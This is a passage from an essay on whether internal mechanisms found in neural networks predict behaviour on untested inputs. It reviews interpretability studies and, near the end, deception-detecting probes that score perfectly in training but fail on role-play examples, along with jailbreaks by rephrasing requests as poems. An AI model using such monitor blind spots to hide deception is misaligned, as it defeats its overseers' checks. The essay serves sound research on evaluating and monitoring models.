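Lee and Dewhurst build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people understand a system by taking a "stance" toward it. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thermostat will do by calculating how its metals expand. Someone taking the design stance assumes it will do what its makers designed it to do. Lee and Dewhurst add a mechanistic stance between these two, in which someone considers how the parts move one another. In the thermostat, a coil turns as the room cools and turns a lever that switches on the gas.

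A developer who expects a chatbot to refuse because it was trained to refuse is taking the design stance. The same-mechanism inference is supposed to improve on this by using knowledge of the parts. If a researcher knows only what "the refusal mechanism" is for, she is still taking the design stance, even if she has found the right components.

### Which differences between mechanisms count?

An investigator also has to decide how closely to look. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type, or where one mechanism ends and another begins, always depends partly on convention. He is criticizing a popular theory of natural kinds, which says that the members of a kind share many properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. Craver doubts that mechanisms are objective enough for supporters of this theory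 to settle disputes about kinds by checking whether the mechanisms are the same.

Lee and Dewhurst use corkscrews to show how much the level of detail matters. A lever corkscrew and an electric one are the same kind of thing if we classify them by what they are for, but not if we classify them by how they work. In more detail, we could also distinguish lever corkscrews by the metal in their handles. None of these classifications is the correct one for every purpose.

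For a particular purpose, though, some ways of grouping things are clearly better than others. Someone who wants to know which corkscrews will work during a power cut needs to separate the electric ones from the rest, and she can ignore what metal they're made of. But this choice is easy only because she already knows what a power cut does. A researcher who wants to know how a model will respond to a new kind of request usually doesn't know in advance which differences inside the model will matter.

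Williams and colleagues have the same doubt about dividing a network into parts. They point out that interpretability researchers often write as if every network had "true" features, or natural places to divide it. They call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition.

Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that mechanisms should be sought at only one of these levels. The firing of a neuron can be a single step in one explanation and a whole process of ion channels opening and closing in another. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what a network does. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

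This is convincing as an account of explanation, but it leaves the same-mechanism inference open to abuse. Suppose one sparse autoencoder finds a single feature for harmful requests, while another, with different settings, finds separate features for requests about weapons and about drugs. A researcher has tested only refusals of requests about weapons, and the new request is about drugs. If she uses the first autoencoder, the feature that was active in every tested refusal is active again, so she predicts that the model will refuse. If she uses the second, the active feature was never active in the tests, so she has no basis for a prediction.

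Both lists may be accurate. By Williams and colleagues' standard, the better one for her purpose is the one that gives better predictions. She can find out which one does by choosing a list, making predictions from it, and counting how many come true. If she keeps both lists until the model answers, she can explain either result. When the model refuses, she can use the first list to say the mechanism was the same, and when it complies, she can use the second to say it was different.

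### When is it fair to revise the phenomenon?

Scientists sometimes have good reasons to change their descriptions after seeing the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest clear statement of the new mechanism was Bechtel and Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, which focused on how scientists discover mechanisms. One step in that process is reconstituting the phenomenon, which means revising the description of what is being explained after learning more about the parts.

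Redescribing the phenomenon can also correct an account of the parts. Dewhurst and Isaac give the example of the ancient physician Galen, who thought the heart moved clean blood past blood that was carrying waste to the lungs, and so took the wall in the middle of the heart to be a filter. William Harvey later compared the heart to a pump, which allowed him to see what its muscles do. The process is usually more gradual. A rough idea of what a system does leads to a sketch of its mechanism, which leads to a more exact description of what the system does, and so on.

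In cognitive neuroscience, Francken, Slors and Craver call a process like this the "cycle of kinds". To find out whether two tasks use the same mental capacity, neuroscientists often check whether the tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain. But to judge whether the mechanisms are the same, they have to decide which differences matter and what lies outside the mechanism, and those decisions depend on which capacity they are trying to explain. This loop isn't necessarily a mistake, because the results of each new experiment can correct an earlier decision. It becomes one if no new results come in and the decisions are supported only by each other.

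Network R shows how a revision can go well or badly. After testing R on (0,0) and (1,1), a researcher claims that it detects whether both inputs are 1. She predicts that it will output 0 on (1,0), but it outputs 1. At least three revised claims fit all the results so far, and she has one input left to try.

| Revised claim | Prediction for (0,1) | R's output |
|---|---|---|
| R detects whether both inputs are 1, but only when the inputs are equal | None | 0 |
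| R detects whether at least one input is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R detects whether $x_1$ is 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two claims go beyond what she had seen. One is false, and the other passes a test it could have failed. The first claim is true, and she can honestly use it to report what she knows. But she would be using it to rescue her original claim if she said that claim was right all along and (1,0) was never a fair test.

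She would have an even better reason to revise her claim if she had evidence besides the failed prediction. For example, she might record the network's activations and see that $g$ switched on for the first time. That would show that a new part had become involved, and she could read the weights of $g$ to work out which other inputs would activate it.

Suppose the chatbot's developers predict that it will refuse harmful requests, and it complies with one written as a poem. They reply that they were explaining its refusal of harmful requests *in prose*. If they said so before the test, the poem doesn't count against them. If they say so only afterward, they should record a failed prediction and test the narrower claim on new prose requests, where it may well do better. But if they exclude only that one poem, they have no reason to expect a different result from the next poem.

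Investigators can choose the phenomenon early and still define it in a way that assumes the answer. For example, developers could announce in advance that they will explain why a model refuses "requests that the model treats as harmful". If they count a request as one of these only when the model refuses it, no request can prove them wrong. They need a domain whose members they can recognize without seeing the model's output, such as requests that a panel of people has judged harmful. They also need to decide beforehand what counts as a refusal.

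Perspectivalists are right that someone has to make these choices and that they needn't make research into mechanisms subjective. Suppose the developers choose the phenomenon, the input domain and the level of detail before they test a new request. Whether the same parts do the same things on that request is then a matter of fact, and whether the model refuses is a separate one, so either could turn out differently from what the developers expected. If they make these choices after seeing the model's response, they can always make them so that the same mechanism goes with the same behavior, but this won't help them predict what the model does with request 502.

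## Do mechanisms found on tested inputs predict behavior on new ones?

Researchers have tried to predict what real networks will do on new inputs from what they found inside them, and the predictions have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This is good evidence that the inference "same mechanism, so same behavior" is neither trivial nor empty, provided that the researchers didn't use the behavior they were predicting to identify the mechanism. Experiments couldn't count against the inference if it were true by definition, or support it if it had no consequences for new inputs.

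For a fair test, researchers must therefore find the mechanism on one set of inputs and describe it well enough that someone could recognize it on others without seeing how the model behaves there. They must then derive a prediction that could be false and check it on inputs they haven't used. They also need to compare it with a baseline prediction that someone could make without looking inside the network. For example, if the model's stated confidence predicts its mistakes just as well, knowing the mechanism hasn't improved the prediction.

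Rival accounts of the mechanism must also predict different behavior on the new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might represent a person's gender directly or might use the person's profession as a stand-in. To find out which account is right, researchers need inputs that are outside the original data and for which the two accounts predict different translations, because reproducing the evidence for either account would not settle the question.

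Researchers can test a circuit on new inputs without testing whether it predicts the model's behavior. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits in an image classifier using one set of images, then measures their accuracy on images of a different kind. This is a useful check on the circuit, but researchers measure a circuit's accuracy with the rest of the network ablated, and the whole network may behave differently on the same images.

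### The indirect-object circuit on harder sentences

That happened with the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues found for choosing between Mary and John. They described it as dropping the name that occurs twice and outputting the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences for which this procedure does not give the right answer.

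In one set, the story continues with "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so both names occur twice and the procedure leaves no name to answer with. In another set, Mary also sits on a bench, so her name occurs three times. Nainani and colleagues reasoned that the circuit should suppress the most repeated name and answer "John". They ran 200 sentences of each kind and measured the logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers the right name.

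| How often Mary's name occurs | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit's score divided by the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (the original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

As predicted, extra mentions of Mary made the task harder, and the model's preference for her name shrank each time. But the model didn't fail, and it still favored Mary with about 89 percent confidence when both names were repeated.

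The circuit alone did better than the model it was supposed to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation of every connection outside the circuit. In the original sentences, only John's name was repeated, so the circuit's only route into the heads that detect repetition started from the second "John". When Mary's name was repeated too, the ablation kept those heads from detecting the repetition. The circuit therefore always suppressed John and answered correctly, but the whole model doesn't work this way.

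Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the harder sentences. The circuits they found had the same 26 heads as the original. They also kept all 110 of the original's connections and added 10 or 20 more, which carried information about the repeated "Mary". So if having the same heads is enough for having the same mechanism, GPT-2 small used one mechanism throughout, even though its preference for the right name fell by almost two thirds. The added connections hadn't mattered in the original sentences, much like the inactive unit $g$ in network R.

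They also found a head that mostly attends to whichever name comes first. The model does better on the harder sentences when Mary comes before John, which the three-step procedure gives no reason to expect.

The first part of this study is a fair test. Wang and colleagues had described the procedure two years earlier, using other sentences, and the prediction that it would fail was specific enough that it could have been wrong. But Nainani and colleagues found that the heads were the same by measuring the model's answers to the harder sentences, so this finding describes what happened on those sentences rather than predicting it.

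A later study shows that a circuit can fail even on the inputs used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 automatically for circuits containing 5 percent of its connections, and scored each circuit on several versions of the indirect-object task. On the usual scale, a circuit that reproduces the model's performance scores 1. In one set of results, a circuit found on sentences with two people scored only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Researchers can't learn much about whether a mechanism carries over to new inputs until they have found one that works on the tested inputs.

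At least one attempt has succeeded more clearly. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and his colleagues used a language model's attention patterns to propose a specific way the model should fail. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gurnee's team then confirmed their account by constructing a kind of visual illusion for the model. But like Wang and colleagues, who repeated both names, they predicted a mistake rather than continued good behavior.

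### When will a language model get the answer right?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* tested the two-stage procedure on a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights. The five tasks were naming the indirect object, saying whether an item's price falls between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction.

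For each task, the researchers started with a simple causal model that earlier work had supported. In the model for the indirect-object task, the main internal variable records whether the right answer is the first name or the second. They then used interchange interventions to find a set of directions in activation space that plays the role of this variable.

For each task, they then chose two changes to the inputs that didn't affect the right answer but made Llama less accurate. For example, they used names from another language, priced items in lira instead of dollars, or added a distracting passage. They wanted to predict which of Llama's answers would be correct.

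Their best method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose Llama answers a new sentence with the first name. The researchers take the activations that should encode "first" from that run and insert them into runs on several familiar sentences that Llama had answered correctly. If Llama now gives the first name in those sentences too, the activations carried a clear signal, and the researchers predict that the new answer was right. If the results are erratic, they predict that it was wrong.

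They compared this with the probability Llama gave to its own answer and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, in this case whether the answer was correct. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| What changed | Llama's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
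|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Currency in the price task | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Rephrased instructions | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. It helped most where the researchers understood the mechanism well. For the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, they knew only how Llama picks an option from a list. On changed versions of these questions, the method only slightly outperformed Llama's own confidence, and on unchanged ones it did slightly worse.

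The probe scored 0.955 on familiar prices, better than counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.63 when the currency changed. Many internal features correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs, but most stop doing so when the inputs change. The features that kept predicting correctness were mostly the ones that also affected the answer when researchers intervened on them. This supports the idea that features that cause the answer predict behavior on new inputs better than features that only correlate with it.

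But some activations in early layers predicted correctness badly even though they had strong effects on Llama's answers. The researchers think that Llama computes these activations easily whether or not it gets the answer right. If so, that part of the mechanism can work just as it did in the tests while Llama gives a wrong answer.

The researchers identified the mechanism independently of the behavior they were predicting, because they located it on familiar inputs and didn't use labels marking which new answers were correct. However, they were predicting whether the model's answer would match the right answer, and counterfactual simulation requires knowing one of the two. The researchers can use the new sentence to work out what the activations should encode, in which case they know the right answer, or they can use Llama's response, in which case they have already run the model. The method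 can help someone decide whether to trust an answer she can't check, but a chatbot's developers can't use it to predict what the chatbot will say to a request that nobody has sent.

The paper also proposes value probing, a method that takes less compute. It checks how clearly the activations encode one of the variable's possible values. It can do this before the model has written anything, which makes it closer to a real forecast. But it was usually less accurate, scoring 0.61 on sentences with names from another language.

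### Which rule has a network learned?

Li and colleagues did predict what networks would output on new inputs, and they did it by looking only at what the networks did with familiar ones. They trained 270 very small language-model-style networks, with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. On the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule adds that the parentheses must pair up properly, so that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols, a string of length $n$ is properly nested when

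$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j.$$

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify every string correctly using either rule. All 270 networks were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested which rule each network had learned, using 1,000 new strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "())(".

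The networks' answers varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least nine in ten, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted the strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. They can't have used this shortcut on the training strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks contain a leftover circuit from early in training, which later training suppressed on familiar strings but not on new ones. If they are right, these networks have the inactive-part problem even though nobody designed them to have it.

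To predict which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting. In "())(", the third symbol is a violation because by then the string has closed more parentheses than it has opened. They called a head "hierarchical" if its attention to each symbol separated violations from all other symbols in at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

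Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no hierarchical head, so a prediction based on the head missed them.

Networks tend to learn the nesting rule more often if they have more than one layer or were trained with certain settings. On networks set aside for testing, a baseline that used only each network's size and training settings achieved an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the hierarchical heads. The heads were the better predictor when the test networks had a combination of depth and training settings that the researchers had held back. Their AUROC was then 0.73, while the baseline's fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

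The pattern found on tested inputs predicted behavior on new ones, but it is less clear whether it also caused that behavior. Li and colleagues ablated the networks' attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. They sorted the heads into two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend to violations. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected if the heads were helping. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only when the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the other symbols. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* after the ablation, so the heads seem to have hindered the rule-following that their presence predicted.

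Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict a behavior while suppressing it. But they got this result by sorting the heads by their behavior on new strings, while the prediction used their behavior on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. This weakens the evidence that the predictive pattern itself worked against the rule.

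They got a simpler result in a second experiment, with 79 networks of about 19 million weights each that had learned to turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb or the main one produced the same question. These rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

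Fifty-nine networks had a head that consistently attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of these, 76 percent mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, but the published figures imply that about 67 percent of all the networks did so. Ablating the heads changed the networks' behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. In this case, the attention pattern seems to be a sign of the rule a network has learned without being one of its causes.

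The study identifies internal patterns independently of the behavior it predicts, so the prediction isn't circular. But it supports a different inference from "same mechanism, so same behavior". Li and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism for nesting, and they say they aim to predict behavior whether or not the patterns cause it. Their evidence that the patterns are informative comes from comparing many networks whose behavior on the new inputs they could check, but the developers of a single chatbot don't have such a collection to compare.

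The ablations also show that the usual way of looking for mechanisms can mislead researchers. Making the parentheses networks spread their attention evenly often changed their answers to new strings a great deal, but it lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. A researcher who ablated these heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered. The size of the effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the size of the effect on new ones, at 0.24.

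### Proving a claim about every input

Any of these predictions could fail on the next input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on them by using a description of a mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy over a network's whole input domain.

Their networks took four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and about 8,300 weights, roughly a million times fewer than Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. They chose four numbers because that gives about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and check the proofs against the actual results.

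The weights of one network show that its head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The other 150 networks worked the same way.

The researchers then wrote programs that read a network's weights and calculate a lower limit on its accuracy. For each program $C$, they proved that

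$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M \text{ over all inputs}$$

for every network $M$ of this design. One program relies on the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If a network gives the right answer on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that mix them. The program therefore has to examine only a small fraction of the inputs.

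| What the proof uses | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism; run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| How the network's paths combine | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Cruder approximations of the attention and of a minor path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer calculations than running every input and guarantees 95 percent accuracy. The shorter proofs guarantee lower accuracy because they have to assume the worst case for anything the researchers haven't explained. In practice, small leftover effects in different parts of a network mostly don't reinforce one another. But Gross and colleagues often couldn't prove this, and a proof that allows for all these effects favoring the wrong answer at once may guarantee almost no accuracy.

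This method avoids the charge of circularity most clearly. The researchers don't have to assume that the same mechanism is at work on a new input, or that no inactive part will switch on there, because the proof covers everything the weights could do. If they misdescribe the mechanism, the guarantee will be disappointingly low but still true. As *Evaluating Explanations* points out, this makes the method useful for judging explanations, since a more accurate description of a network tends to give a better guarantee.

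Even so, a guarantee of average accuracy doesn't identify the inputs on which the network fails. An accuracy of 95.3 percent can still leave nearly 800,000 wrong answers, and someone looking for a jailbreak needs to find only one. The method also requires a formal definition of the right answer, which is easy to write for "the largest of four numbers" but which nobody has for "refuses harmful requests".

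Researchers have since extended compact proofs to networks that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock) and related mathematical operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write the proofs by hand as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. It explores whether a crosscoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, could supply the description of the model that a proof needs.

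Other researchers have tried to prove claims about a limited region of inputs instead of the whole domain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents methods for finding circuits in image classifiers that provably agree with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove claims about how attention behaves when an input changes slightly, such as which positions still receive the most attention. Such proofs could show that part of a mechanism still operates on untested inputs, without checking the model's output.

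Together, results like these could support two of the same-mechanism inference's premises: that the mechanism is at work on the new input and that nothing else interferes. But they cover only small changes to inputs researchers already have. Slightly adjusting a photograph's brightness may count as a small change, but rewriting a harmful request as a poem or translating it into Portuguese probably doesn't.

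### What could a developer claim about untested inputs?

Developers argue that a model is safe in documents such as system cards, which report how they tested it, and safety cases, which argue that it is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim in one of these that a detector inside the model will catch it when it deceives people. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much such a claim could depend on the choice of test. The paper describes five probes trained to recognize deception from a model's activations. Three of them scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the kind used in training.

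The researchers then tested the probes on two other sets of examples. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one set, but the best score on the other, which involved role-playing, was 0.706. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned to recognize something about how the training examples presented deception. In the training set and the easier test, the answers themselves were identical, and only the instructions at the start of the conversation made them honest or deceptive. In the role-playing examples, the deception was in what the model wrote.

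The probe could still work well in a bigger model. A similar probe by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, scored 0.964 on the role-playing examples with Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers think the model's larger size may explain the difference. But a developer couldn't have predicted either score from the perfect scores on familiar examples.

A probe also doesn't show that the activations it reads cause the deception. Joshi and colleagues say that predicting refusals from a layer's activations supports only the claim that information about refusal is available there. Similarly, if researchers worked out which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a successful jailbreak, their finding would be about that one request. They would need a causal model of the network to apply it to others.

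To support a claim about untested requests with an internal mechanism, a developer would therefore need to publish the mechanism, the tests that revealed it, and what they had predicted for other kinds of requests before trying them. They would also need to report how often those predictions were right and how often someone could have predicted the behavior correctly from the requests alone. Without that comparison, readers couldn't tell whether looking inside the model had helped.
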